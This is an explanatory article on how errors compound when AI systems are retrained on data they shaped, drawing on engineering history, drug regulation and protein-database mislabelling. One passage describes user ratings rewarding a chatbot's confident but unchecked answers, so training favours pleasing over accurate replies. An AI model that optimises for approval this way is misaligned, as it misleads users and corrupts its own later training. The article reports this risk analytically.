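# Feedback loops in continually learning systems and how errors spread as they are adopted

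## What is a feedback loop in a system that keeps learning?

A feedback loop is a cycle in which a system's output changes its later input. In artificial intelligence, such loops appear when developers retrain a model on data it helped to produce. The data may be text it generated, ratings of its answers, records of decisions it shaped, or the writing of people who learned something from it. A mistake in one version can then end up in the next version's training data. Engineers had a vocabulary for such cycles long before language models existed, and most of it applies to language models too.

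### Correcting and reinforcing feedback

A thermostat switches the heating on when a room falls below a chosen temperature. The warmth reaches the thermostat's sensor, which switches the heating off again. Engineers call this correcting feedback (also balancing, or negative, feedback) because it works against any departure from the setting. A microphone next to its own loudspeaker is an example of reinforcing feedback. The microphone picks up a cough, the amplifier makes it louder, the loudspeaker sends it into the room, and the microphone picks it up again. If the sound returns at half its strength, it rings briefly and dies out, but if it returns stronger than it left, it grows into a howl until the amplifier can go no louder.

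The loop gain is the factor by which one trip round the loop multiplies an error. The error shrinks with each trip if the gain is below one and grows if it is above one. Moving the microphone away from the loudspeaker lowers the gain without changing the microphone or the amplifier.

A model's error is any gap between its output and what is true or wanted. A bias is an error that leans consistently in one direction or against one group. A thermometer that reads sometimes a degree high and sometimes a degree low has errors but no consistent bias. If it always reads two degrees low, it is biased, and a thermostat that relies on it will keep the room two degrees too warm. How well feedback corrects a system therefore depends on how accurate the measurement is. In a learning system, a stable signal serves the same purpose as an accurate thermometer. This signal is the part of the training data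 that does not depend on the model, such as measured facts or independent human work.

Delay can also make a system overshoot. Radiators go on giving off heat after the boiler stops, so a room with slow radiators can get too hot, then too cold, then too hot again. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) applies the theory of such systems to automated decisions and cautions against treating "negative" as a synonym for safe. A system with negative feedback may never settle, and a limit such as the amplifier's maximum volume can keep positive feedback from growing indefinitely. The paper also notes that some writers use "negative feedback loop" to mean one with bad results, so the plainer words "reinforcing" and "correcting" are a better choice.

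### Weights, versions and notes

A language model is essentially a file of billions of numbers, called weights. In training, a program runs text through the model and gradually adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next word. Developers usually then train it on examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to raise a score called the reward signal. Then they freeze the weights, and after that nothing a user types changes them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the order as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Evaluators therefore test the same version that users later get.

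Later, the developers gather newer data, part of it from use, fit the model again and release the result. This is retraining, and a training round runs from one release to the next. Broadly, a continually learning system is any system whose behaviour keeps changing this way, whether a round takes hours or a year. The Oxford piece uses "continual learning" only when the weights change while the model is serving users.

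Many products seem to learn between releases because they keep notes. Software can save a user's name or a past correction as text and put it back into the model's context, the text it works from when it produces an answer. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, for instance, lets the company's model Claude create, read, update and delete files that persist between sessions, while the model's weights stay the same. *Learning on the Job* (2026), a paper from The Memory Company, describes a system that turned successes, failures and corrections into short written rules, which a frozen model looked up when it did similar work. Success rates rose from trial to trial as the rules accumulated, but stayed flat for the same models without them. A store of rules like this creates a small feedback loop, since a mistaken rule affects the next piece of work and perhaps the next rule, though someone can open the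 file and delete it.

Weights have no such line to delete. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, wrote twenty invented facts, one after another, into a small open model, Qwen3-4B. A typical one was that a metal named Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. With the fact in its prompt, the original model gave an acceptable answer to 91% of questions, against 4% without it. Facts in the weights fared much worse. After the twentieth write, the model answered only 1% of questions about the earlier facts correctly if the training had repeated each fact as a bare statement, and 46% if it had used 24 varied examples of each. (The grading behind these two figures was stricter than that behind the 91%.)

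The model retained traces of facts it seemed to have forgotten. The researchers looked at the repeated-statement runs and picked out the facts about which the model now failed every question. Training had raised the probability the model assigned to the sentence stating each fact, and a median of 69% of that increase remained. Later training may therefore keep a wrong fact out of a model's answers without removing it, though a model this small is only a rough guide to much larger ones.

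### Four routes from output back to input

Suppose a chatbot tells gardeners that the Tarrow pear, an imaginary variety, dies in frost. In fact, the tree tolerates hard winters well. The false claim can return to the model in four ways.

The model's own text or images can enter the training data. Gardening websites publish articles drafted with the chatbot, the developer collects the web again to train the next version, and the claim now appears in forty articles instead of none. The varied wording of those articles may make the problem worse. O'Neill and colleagues found that a model trained on one repeated statement could often recite a fact but not use it, and that varied examples closed most of this gap.

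Some developers deliberately feed a model's output back into training. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods in which a model generates training examples, selects among them and trains on the selection, without continuous human supervision. Models also help choose which human writing goes into training. FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of web pages, was built using a filter that scores pages for educational value and was trained on a language model's annotations. If the annotating model had learned the mistake about the pear, such a filter could give a low score to the one page that is correct.

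Users' ratings and behaviour can become the reward signal. For example, a gardener might ask a chatbot why a tree died. The chatbot could confidently blame frost in one sentence, or it could list five possible causes and suggest digging up the roots to check. If the gardener gives the short answer a thumbs-up, or just stops asking, the developer's software counts it as a success. The signal measures the gardener's satisfaction, so training makes similar answers more likely without anyone checking whether frost killed the tree.

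The model's decisions can determine which outcomes anyone observes. A chain of nurseries uses the model to plan deliveries and sends no Tarrow pears to cold districts, so its records contain no trees that lived through a hard winter or died in one. When the developer trains the next version on those records, nothing in them contradicts the mistake. Pagan and colleagues give the real examples of lending software, which gets repayment data only from people who received a loan, and predictive policing software, which registers crime only in the neighbourhoods that officers patrol.

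A decision can also alter the outcome itself. Gardeners who hear that the pear is sensitive to frost may wrap it so tightly that it rots, and the loss is then recorded as frost damage. When a prediction affects the outcome it predicts, researchers call this performativity. It can make a forecast look right or wrong, and *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of this literature, gives a hospital example of each. A forecast that a patient will probably die can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient's death then makes the forecast look right. A forecast that a patient will soon be back in hospital can prompt follow-up care that keeps the patient at home, which makes the forecast look wrong. A developer who retrains on the readmission records without noting who received the extra care may produce a model that rates such patients as being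 at low risk of readmission.

Finally, people can learn a claim from the chatbot and repeat it. A reader of the chatbot's advice writes a guide to fruit trees, a college teacher sets the guide as reading, and the students answer questions on gardening forums. People wrote all of this, so a filter against machine-made text lets it through. The developer may even count it as part of the stable signal, though it no longer belongs there because the chatbot has influenced it. The routes can also combine, since the same students will rate the chatbot's answers and may well prefer the ones that agree with what they learned.

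### The classification by Pagan and colleagues

The four routes describe what comes back to the system. Pagan and colleagues classify loops by which part of the process a decision changes, and they checked their categories against 24 papers on automated decisions.

| Loop | What the decision changes | Example | Bias it can affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who takes part | Non-native speakers give up on a voice assistant that serves them badly | Representation: the data leave out part of the population |
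| Individual | The people themselves | Recommended news articles shift a reader's opinions | Historical: the data are accurate, but earlier decisions made the world they describe unequal |
| Feature | The measurements that go into the model | Repaying a loan raises the borrower's credit score | Measurement: the measure fits some people or groups less well |
| ML model | Which cases enter the training data | Hiring software gets data on skills only from the candidates an employer took on | Representation |
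| Outcome | The result, before anyone records it | A higher interest rate makes a borrower more likely to default | Measurement |

These loops match the four routes only loosely. Decisions that determine what anyone observes create the ML model loop, and also the outcome loop when they change the result. The spread of claims through people is close to the individual loop. Ratings and behaviour involve the feature loop, because the time someone spends on an item depends on what the system displayed. They also involve the sampling loop, because users who leave stop supplying ratings. Pagan and colleagues also distinguish "adversarial" versions, in which people respond strategically, for example by opening several credit lines to improve their score.

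Training on a model's own text has no exact counterpart in the table. In the ML model loop, decisions affect which real outcomes enter the data. The loans are real, and each borrower either repaid or did not, whereas a text generator adds text that doesn't record any real outcome.

Feedback loops don't always make bias worse. Pagan and colleagues simulated a recommender system with 1,000 users in two groups, one more interested in a certain item than the other. In one run, users who did not receive the recommendation left, and newcomers tended to come from whichever group was already larger. The less interested group fell from 504 members to 89 and stayed there. In another run, recommendations changed people's tastes, and the groups moved to opposite extremes. Both runs settled, but at a point few people would have chosen. In a third run, the system started by underestimating one group's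 interest. It used clicks to measure interest and kept updating its estimate, and the bias shrank to about zero. These are toy models with rules set by the researchers, but they show that the direction of a loop depends on what is fed back into the system.

### How often the loop closes

The length of a training round varies widely between systems. At one extreme, frozen versions never change after release. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) gives a practical reason not to update them. Once developers release a file of weights, it accumulates benchmark reports, integration tests, reviews by people who tried to make the model misbehave, and increasingly an outside sign-off. All of these refer to those exact weights, so the model loses its certification if the weights change. At the other extreme, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a model in the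 coding tool Cursor that gets a new version as often as every five hours.

Most widely used language models fall in between, and as of late 2026 their makers still update them by releasing new versions. Anthropic states in its documentation that it does not update the weights of an existing model ID and that it releases updated versions under new IDs. Its *Models overview* lists numbered versions, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. In January 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative described OpenAI's models in the same way and judged that the most advanced models did not yet learn during use at scale.

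Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes two partial measures. Developers mix old data with new data so that the model keeps what it has already learned, or they add a thin layer of trainable weights on top of a frozen base, which works for small updates.

For most of these models, then, the loop runs through successive versions. The long delay leaves time to test each version before release, but it also lets a mistake spread before any correction arrives. If a gardener corrects the chatbot about the Tarrow pear today, the weights behind the answer don't change. The correction may reach the next version some months later, along with whatever articles, ratings, delivery records and fruit-tree guides the mistake has produced in the meantime. Because loop gain is measured per round rather than per day, an error that grows by a tenth each round will grow far faster in a system that closes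 its loop several times a day, and an error that shrinks will vanish sooner.

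## What kept errors from compounding in earlier technologies?

Manufacturers learned from their customers long before software could collect data on them. Aircraft, boilers and medicines all went on sale with mistakes in them, and many improved after people noticed a fault, reported it, found the cause and changed a drawing, a formula or a rule. This process was slow and often failed, but because it relied on people, a mistake in one version seldom altered the evidence used to design the next.

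### Learning by doing and learning by using

Factories get better at making things as they make more of them. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer T. P. Wright found that the labour needed for the Nth airframe of a type followed a simple formula. Geanakoplos, in *Arrow's 'Learning by Doing' and Complexity Economics*, gives it as bN^(−1/3), where b is the hours needed for the first airframe. If the first takes 100,000 hours, the eighth takes 50,000 and the sixty-fourth 25,000. Each doubling of N cuts the hours by about a fifth, since 2^(−1/3) is about 0.79. Rosenberg, Thompson and Belsley (1978), in *Technological Change and Productivity Growth in the Air Transport Industry*, also report a saving of about 20% per doubling, from studies of American airframes in the Second World War.

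Kenneth Arrow's *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing* brought such findings into growth theory in 1962. Arrow tied technical progress to experience, whereas economists had treated it as something that simply arrived with time. He argued that people learn by solving new problems rather than repeating old ones. At the Horndal steelworks in Sweden, a favourite example in this literature, output per working hour rose by about 2% a year for 15 years with the same plant and techniques. Rosenberg and colleagues warn that some savings credited to learning may have had other causes. Lower costs can also be the cause of higher output, since a cheaper product sells more.

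All of this learning happens inside the factory. In *Learning by using* (1983), the economist Nathan Rosenberg argued that his fellow economists had overlooked at least one other kind, the knowledge that people gain only when customers use a product. His main case was aircraft. An airliner has many parts that affect one another, and wind tunnel results could be wrong in either direction, so manufacturers start out overcautious with an untried model. Airlines learn only through long service how much maintenance an engine needs and how long its parts last, and they can then run those parts for longer than the maker first allowed. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the direct cost of flying a Boeing 707 fell from 1.56 cents per seat-mile in 1959 to 1.0 cents in 1964.

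Some of what airlines learned changed only their own procedures, but other lessons led to changes in the aircraft. Douglas altered the DC-8's wings, fitted better engines and lengthened the body, so later models carried up to 251 passengers, compared with 123 in early ones. The energy cost per seat-mile fell by more than half.

Early service could also reveal problems. Rosenberg's *Inside the Black Box* (1982) describes the first year of Pratt & Whitney's JT3D jet engine, when maintenance costs rose because the engine ran too hot for its lubricants and parts wore out too fast. Mechanics and engineers dealt with the problem as part of maintenance. Costs then fell, typically to 30% of their initial level over a decade.

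### Why some faults appear only in use

Cost curves show that people learned, but not how. In *How "Learning by Doing" is Done*, Eric von Hippel and Marcie Tyre (1995) studied individual faults in two new machines that a large computer manufacturer had developed for its own factories. The solder paste profiler used a laser to inspect tiny dots of solder paste on a circuit board. The component placer, a robot arm with a camera, placed each chip's metal legs on those dots. Separate groups had designed the two machines, and different factories had first used them. When the study began, the first profiler had been in service for 18 months and the first placer for two years.

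Von Hippel and Tyre counted a problem if it had appeared after installation, was serious enough to repair, and had a known cause. They found 27, 12 affecting the profiler and 15 the placer. Users or developers had known about five beforehand but had not yet solved them. No one had anticipated the other 22. For each of these, they asked where the information needed to prevent it had been when the engineers designed the machine.

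| Where the information was | Profiler | Placer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the factory, but unknown to the designers | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Known to the designers, who did not use it | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Nowhere yet: the machine's users created it later | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Nowhere yet: other people in the factory created it later | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The placer's camera, for example, had to pick out metal patterns against the surface of the board. It worked in the laboratory but sometimes failed in the factory, where some boards were light yellow. The samples the factory had sent the designers all happened to be green. The designers never asked whether the colour varied, and the factory staff did not know that it mattered.

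The placer's designers knew that chips would land on solder paste but did not see why this mattered. They used adhesive tape in the laboratory because solder would have brought the work under hazardous materials rules. In the factory, the legs of some chips landed on the sides of the mounds of paste and slid off. Other faults arose only after someone changed the factory. Some months after the profiler arrived, engineers working on another step made a plastic film on the boards slightly thinner. The profiler's laser began to pass through the film to metal layers inside the board, so the machine measured from the wrong surface.

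Von Hippel and Tyre call the process of discovery "interference finding". A machine and a factory each have a vast number of properties, and only a few combinations clash. There are far too many combinations for an engineer to check in advance, but when the machine runs in the factory, a clash shows up as an obvious failure. Most of the clashes present from the start appeared within a month. Designers can catch more of them beforehand with realistic simulations, systematic searches for possible causes of failure and wide safety margins, all of which cost money.

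The engineers could not tell what to fix just from knowing that a machine had failed. *The Situated Nature of Adaptive Learning in Organizations* (Tyre and von Hippel, 1997), a second paper on the same 27 problems, traced each repair through interviews with the main user and main engineer of each machine, first separately and then together, with logbooks to aid recall. The engineers could understand only two of the problems without seeing them. They made 61 trips to the factory or back to the laboratory, and on 53 of these they mainly observed, tested or handled equipment rather than discussing problems with colleagues.

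In one case, users kept reporting that the placer was "drifting". The engineer concluded over the phone that they were programming it wrongly, but they assured him they were not. When he finally went to the factory, he saw at once that two screws on the camera head had come loose.

The counts cover only two machines in one company, both of which eventually succeeded, and they leave out any problem whose cause nobody had found. They are therefore good evidence of how new products surprise their makers, but a poor guide to how often this happens.

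### How each safeguard stops an error

If the users' complaints had altered the placer automatically, its programming would probably have changed while the screws stayed loose. An engineer can consider whether a complaint points to the real cause before acting on it. This safeguard weakens when people stop using their own judgement. Nancy Leveson, a software safety specialist, gives an example in an article from the early 1990s, reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021). An airline gave its maintenance staff a computer program that recommended decisions, and the quality of maintenance fell because the staff came to depend on it. Quality rose again after the airline changed the program to give only information, and only when staff requested it.

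When every copy of a technology has the same fixed design, people can find a fault once and correct it everywhere. In the late 1950s, three American test centres repeatedly loaded airframes of the B-47 bomber to see where they would break. According to AFGROW, a reference site on metal fatigue, two beams along the top of the fuselage failed in Boeing's test after about a month, and the same beams failed in Douglas's a month later. Because the design was the same, the first break was a warning about every other aircraft of that type. If each aircraft had kept changing in its own way, engineers might have learned little about one by testing another.

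The delay between complaint and redesign leaves time for tests. It also lets complaints accumulate, so a designer can tell a recurring problem from an isolated one.

Measurement that is independent of the product shows whether a repair worked. In an example that von Hippel and Tyre borrow from the architect Christopher Alexander, a worker flattens a metal face by inking a standard steel block, rubbing the face against it, grinding away the spots that pick up ink, and trying again. The block stays flat whatever the worker does to the face, so it gives a stable signal.

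The designers of the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, gave up this kind of independence. Leveson explains that such machines normally had hardware that blocked a dangerous beam whatever the computer did. The Therac-25's designers moved these checks into the software, so the same software could fail both at delivering the treatment and at checking it. Leveson's *Medical Devices* reports that the machine massively overdosed six people between June 1985 and January 1987, and that there was never an official investigation of the accidents. The manufacturer eventually added hardware protection.

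Staged release limits how many people encounter an error before anyone understands it. When electricity companies moved to larger generating units, they had good reason to build only a handful in the first two or three years, because some faults took years of operation to appear. Building more units at once would not have revealed those faults any sooner, and would have left more units to repair.

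Incident reporting warns other customers about a fault that one customer has encountered. Outside investigators can then look for the cause with no design or reputation to defend. A recall takes the faulty copies out of use, even if nobody has a better design yet. It works best when the maker knows where every copy went, and it cannot remove information that others have already copied into their own records.

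With several suppliers, customers can switch when one product fails, and comparing the products may reveal the fault. This only works if the suppliers' faults differ. Leveson discusses a technique in which separate teams write the same program and a computer takes the majority answer. Engineers borrowed it from hardware, where identical parts fail at random moments. Several experiments cast doubt on the assumption that separately written programs fail independently, and if two programs out of three share a mistake, the majority answer will be wrong.

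Finally, liability makes manufacturers or operators pay for harm, which gives them a reason to look for errors. But it does not give them the knowledge to correct those errors, as was the case with steam boilers.

### Steam boilers

James Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton built engines that ran on steam at 5 to 15 pounds per square inch. Higher pressure could give more power at lower cost, but Watt opposed it because he expected explosions. Soon after their patent expired in 1800, Oliver Evans in the United States and Richard Trevithick in England introduced high-pressure engines. These engines first came into wide use on steamboats, where, as Leveson recounts, boilers often exploded and killed passengers and crew.

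Engineers first added safety valves to steam boilers, which let steam out at a dangerous pressure, and lead plugs, which melted if the boiler got too hot, but the number of explosions kept rising. Engineers had learned a lot about the engine but very little about the boiler, including how corrosion weakened it and how pressure built up inside. They had also assumed operators would be careful, but many were poorly trained and could get more work out of an engine by overriding its safety devices. Critics usually blamed explosions on the owner or operator, so the feedback seldom reached the designer, who could have changed the boiler.

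In 1817, a committee of the British Parliament recommended frequent inspections, without result. In the United States, the Commissioner of Patents estimated that 233 steamboat explosions between 1816 and 1848 had killed 2,562 people and injured 2,097. The Franklin Institute in Philadelphia spent six years investigating the causes, with a federal grant for its apparatus. Its researchers disproved several popular theories of why boilers exploded, wrote guidelines for building safer ones and urged Congress to regulate them.

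Both countries tried liability before they tried detailed rules. New laws required those responsible for a fatal accident to compensate passengers' families if there had been neglect, but set no criteria for inspections or qualifications for engineers. Explosions did not decline. In 1852 Congress passed a stricter law for steamboats and created an agency to enforce it, and steamboat accidents fell. Locomotives and factory boilers, which the law did not cover, kept exploding. This suggests that the rules reduced accidents, though Leveson gives no separate accident counts for the two groups.

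Britain enforced high standards later in the century. In 1905 boiler explosions killed 14 people there and 383 in the United States, which had about twice the population. American insurers began to cover equipment that owners had built and run with great care, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers helped establish uniform boiler codes. A code turns what engineers learned from past explosions into requirements for every later boiler, including boilers made by people who have never seen one fail.

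Throughout these decades the same fault recurred but did not compound. An explosion in 1830 did not weaken the boilers of 1831, and it was obviously a failure. The toll rose as more people travelled and worked near high-pressure steam.

Leveson thought that computers in her own time had improved much faster than methods for writing reliable programs, just as engines had improved faster than boilers. She recommended, among other things, keeping critical software simple enough to check. She contrasted the shutdown system of a Canadian nuclear plant, which had about 6,000 lines of code, with a British one that had 100,000 lines and could not be checked with the more sophisticated methods.

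### Air accidents and near misses

In aviation, a single crash could change a whole fleet. On 31 March 1931, a Fokker airliner crashed in Kansas, killing the famous football coach Knute Rockne. According to Rosenberg and colleagues' account of what followed, investigators attributed the crash to rot in a wooden part of the wing, and the government ordered regular inspections of all such wings. Each inspection meant removing the plywood covering and gluing it back on, which cost too much to be worthwhile. The airline TWA stopped flying its Fokkers, relied on Ford aircraft in the meantime, and asked five manufacturers for something better. Douglas's response led to the DC-3, which became the standard airliner of the late 1930s.

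The Comet, the first jet airliner, shows why engineers need to find the cause of a failure before they try to fix it. It entered service in 1952. After one broke up over the Mediterranean in January 1954, the operator made modifications and resumed flights in March, although nobody had established the cause. A second Comet broke up in April. Investigators then put a complete fuselage into a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside, as flights would, until the metal split. The cause was fatigue, the gradual cracking of metal under repeated loads.

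Governments later separated investigating the causes of accidents from deciding whom to punish. Under international rules, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and recommends safety changes, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes and enforces the rules. The investigators can therefore criticise the regulator as well as the airline and the manufacturer.

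Confidential reporting in aviation grew out of a crash that a warning might have prevented. On 1 December 1974, a TWA flight approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United told its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

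The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in 1976 to collect reports of mistakes and near misses, which are far more common than crashes. Pilots and air traffic controllers send their reports to NASA, which has no power to punish airline crews. NASA's staff remove the names, look for hazards and send out alerts. The person who made a mistake often knows the most about it but has the most to lose by reporting it, so the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report within ten days.

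Blaming that person can also hide the underlying fault. Leveson cites an Air Force study of 681 in-flight emergencies, in which crews recovered from equipment and maintenance failures 659 times and made errors in only ten cases. The number of voluntary reports also depends on people's willingness to write them, so a rise may reflect more danger or only more trust.

### Drug trials and monitoring after approval

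Drug regulation combines most of these safeguards. A company first tests a compound in the laboratory and on animals, then typically in 20 to 100 people, then in up to several hundred, and then in a few hundred to a few thousand. It can stop testing at each stage before putting more people at risk. The substance stays the same, so the trial results also apply to later batches.

In the main drug trials, researchers usually assign patients at random to receive the drug, a dummy pill or an existing treatment. Where possible, neither the patients nor their doctors know which. These precautions keep people's opinions of the drug from affecting the results. Without them, a doctor who believed in the drug might give it to healthier patients, or notice improvement more readily in those who took it.

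Even a large trial can miss rare harms. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000. In a trial with 3,000 people taking it, the chance of seeing even one case is 1 − (0.9999)^3,000, or about 26%. Once a million people have taken the drug, there should be about a hundred cases. Regulators therefore collect reports from doctors and patients after approval, and can add a warning, restrict the drug or withdraw it.

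Drug safety checks also followed disasters. In 1937 an American company sold a medicine dissolved in a poisonous liquid without testing it for safety, and more than a hundred people died. The next year Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. Thalidomide, a sedative, went on sale in West Germany in 1957, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. By the time doctors in Germany and Australia linked it to malformed limbs in 1961, it had harmed thousands of children. The United States largely escaped because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept asking the company applying to sell it there for better evidence. In 1962 Congress also required proof that new drugs worked, and in 1964 Britain set up a national scheme for doctors to report suspected side effects.

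Reports worked well for thalidomide because the injuries were so unusual. They work badly when a drug makes a common illness more common, since each case looks ordinary. The painkiller rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, came on the American market in 1999. A trial in 2000 found more heart attacks among people taking it than among those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. The safeguard requires someone to interpret such evidence, but here the company selling the drug did so, and it explained the difference by saying that naproxen protected the heart. Merck did not withdraw rofecoxib until 2004, when a trial found about twice as many heart attacks and strokes with the drug as with a placebo. By then, tens of millions of people had taken it.

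### Late safeguards and slow corrections

In all three cases, the rules changed only after people had died, sometimes decades later. In April 1988, part of the upper fuselage of an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 tore away in flight, which drew wide attention to fatigue in ageing aircraft. Airlines and regulators tightened maintenance in the meantime, but new FAA rules on widespread fatigue damage did not take effect until January 2011 (Mitchell, 2011, *Breaking Up is Hard(er) to Do*), almost 23 years after the accident.

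Slow cycles delayed good changes as well as bad ones. During the AIDS epidemic, patients who expected to die within a year or two could not wait five years for a trial to finish. In 1988 protesters gathered at the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs. In 1992 the agency adopted a procedure for approving some drugs on early evidence, with further trials to follow. This helped some patients sooner but left more uncertainty to resolve after approval.

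Strict rules can also hold back a useful technology. Leveson reports that critics blamed heavy regulation for Britain's slow adoption of electricity in the late nineteenth century, citing insulation requirements that were stricter than necessary. British engineers replied that the Americans' faster progress had come with more accidents.

"When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," the philosopher David Collingridge wrote in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), quoted in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018). By the time a technology's harm to society is plain, people have built so much around it that changing it is slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that groups with an interest in keeping a technology grow up around it and obstruct control. Thomas Hart Benton, a US senator who helped to defeat a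 bill on steamboat boilers, argued that nearly all owners were men of the highest integrity. He said that he had never had an accident and always asked whether the machinery was in good order before he boarded.

Von Hippel and Tyre's yellow circuit boards fit the first half of the dilemma, that a technology's problems are hard to foresee before it is widely used. Steam boilers fit it less well, because Watt predicted the explosions before high-pressure engines were common. He could not stop his competitors, and many engineers thought the economic gains were worth the risk. The second half, that a technology is hard to control once people depend on it, also has exceptions. Congress regulated steamboats in 1852, when river trade already depended on them.

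Collingridge advised preferring technologies that people can easily correct after discovering a mistake. A drug company that finds a dangerous side effect can stop shipping tablets within days. But the Comet's makers didn't get a redesigned aircraft back into airline service until 1958, and the larger and more productive Boeing 707 followed within weeks.

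## What happened when shared records were copied without checks?

A wrong entry in a shared database can make later entries wrong too, because people and programs copy from it. Biologists, medical researchers and newspapers had this problem long before developers trained models on model output, and the biologists kept records good enough to measure it.

### How a protein gets its label

Biologists write a protein as a string of letters, one for each small molecule in its chain. Machines now produce these sequences cheaply, but finding out what a protein does takes laboratory work, and laboratories have tested only a tiny fraction of known proteins. For the rest, a program usually searches a database for a protein with a similar sequence and copies that protein's label, called an annotation. Similar proteins often descend from a common ancestor and do the same job, so the copied label is a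 reasonable guess.

Levy, Ouzounis and colleagues (2005), in *Probabilistic annotation of protein sequences based on functional classifications*, give two main reasons why a program can mislabel a protein when it copies the label of a similar one. The similar protein may do a different job, or its own label may already be wrong. The second problem becomes a feedback loop when the newly labelled proteins join the database that the program searches next time. Goudey, Geard and colleagues (2022), in *Propagation, detection and correction of errors using the sequence database network*, describe such loops both within and between databases. By then, the public archive GenBank alone held more than 2.5 billion sequences, far more than experts could check.

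Copied labels are normally hard to detect because they look like any other label, but in one case a spelling mistake exposed the copying. Biologists often mark an uncertain label "putative", and *Annotation inconsistencies beyond sequence similarity-based function prediction* reports 99 protein entries where the word was misspelled "Putaitve". Of these, 62 fell into eight families of similar proteins, as one would expect if programs had copied the label between related proteins.

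### The percolation model

In 2002 Walter Gilks, Benjamin Audit and colleagues published a probabilistic model of a database that grows by copying. They called the spread of mistakes through it "percolation". Their 2005 follow-up paper, *Percolation of annotation errors through hierarchically structured protein sequence databases*, uses the phrase "chains of misannotation". In Audit's summary of the 2002 model, the spread of wrong labels leads to "a systematic deterioration of database quality".

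A simpler model than the published one is enough to show why. Suppose a database starts with N₀ entries, and a share C₀ of them are correct. Each new entry copies its label from an existing entry picked at random. A correct label has a probability p of being wrong for the new protein, and a wrong label never becomes right by being copied. When the database has grown to N entries, the share of correct ones is close to

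C = C₀ × (N₀/N)^p

Suppose a record starts with 10,000 entries, 98% of them labeled correctly, and one copy in twenty introduces an error (p = 0.05). When it reaches 10 million entries, the share of correct labels, C, is 0.98 × (1/1,000)^0.05, or about 0.69, so 31% of the labels are wrong. The average entry is then about seven copies away from an original, and each copy could have added an error. With perfect copying (p = 0), the share of wrong labels would stay at 2%, although their number would rise from 200 to 200,000.

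Laboratory work is the stable signal here. If experimenters correctly identify half of all new proteins and programs copy labels for the other half, the error share levels off just below 5%. If experimenters identify only one in ten, the error share reaches 20% at 10 million entries and eventually levels off at about 31%.

The share of wrong labels depends heavily on p. Levy and colleagues tested their own label-transfer method on about 28,000 enzymes (proteins that speed up chemical reactions), treating the existing labels as correct. It got about 1% wrong overall, but only 0.2% in the 90% of cases with the highest confidence. With p at 1%, the same thousandfold growth would leave 8.5% of labels wrong instead of 31%. Levy and colleagues suggested attaching a probability to each label and not copying unreliable ones. However, many enzymes are harder to tell apart than those in a tidy test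 set, and programs often used cruder methods.

### Error rates in four databases

*Annotation Error in Public Databases* (Schnoes, Brown and colleagues, 2009) measured how many labels were wrong in 37 enzyme families whose chemistry was known in detail from laboratory work. It examined 7,255 sequences that four databases had assigned to these families. Two of the databases, TrEMBL and GenBank's NR, got most of their labels automatically. KEGG, a database of metabolic pathways, appeared to have taken many of its labels from other databases. In the fourth, Swiss-Prot, expert curators checked entries against published experiments.

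The researchers checked whether each sequence had the patterns typical of its supposed family, had the amino acids required for the reaction, and scored well enough against a statistical profile of the family. When laboratories later tested 27 of the proteins, the results agreed with this procedure in 26 cases.

Error rates differed widely between the six larger groups, or superfamilies, that the 37 families belong to. In the enolase superfamily, an average of 24% of labels were wrong in NR and 22% in both TrEMBL and KEGG. In the crotonase superfamily, the averages were 12% in NR, 32% in TrEMBL and 46% in KEGG. The average in the worst superfamily was above 60%, and ten of the 37 families had error rates above 80% in at least one database. Swiss-Prot averaged zero or very nearly zero in four of the six superfamilies. The automatic databases also did well in the terpene cyclases, with 5% of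 labels wrong in NR, 8% in TrEMBL and 3% in KEGG, compared with 4% in Swiss-Prot.

Errors also became more common. Almost none of the sequences submitted to NR in 1993 had a wrong label, compared with about 40% of those from 2005. Schnoes and colleagues had expected better methods and more data to bring the rate down.

About 85% of the mistakes in NR were labels more specific than the evidence allowed. One bacterial protein was labelled as the enzyme mandelate racemase, but its sequence matched a different enzyme. Eleven very similar proteins had the same wrong label. Schnoes and colleagues thought the label had probably been copied, and they saw many such clusters form around a single early mistake. But the same program could also have made the same mistake twelve times. NR did not record how each label had arisen, so nobody could work out how much of the 40% came from copying and how much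 from new errors.

### Why corrections did not spread

NR was partly an archive that preserved what scientists had submitted, so its staff could not rewrite a label that belonged to the submitter. When Schnoes and colleagues rechecked a random 111 of the NR sequences they had found to be mislabeled, 107 still had the same label and only three had a corrected one.

Database errors can persist despite clear experimental results. Laboratory work had identified one soybean protein as a glutathione transferase and had found that a different enzyme was the plant's real glyoxalase I. The NR database still listed the first protein as glyoxalase I, and so did Swiss-Prot, even though it has curators.

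Even a submitter willing to correct an error could fix only one copy. Goudey and colleagues point out that the same error may need correcting in many records and several databases, often without any note of where it came from. *On Patterns and Re-Use in Bioinformatics Databases* (2017) adds that databases generally attach references to a whole record, which may contain many separate statements, so a reader can see which papers someone consulted but not which statements each paper supports. Without better records, nobody could trace and withdraw every copy of a bad label.

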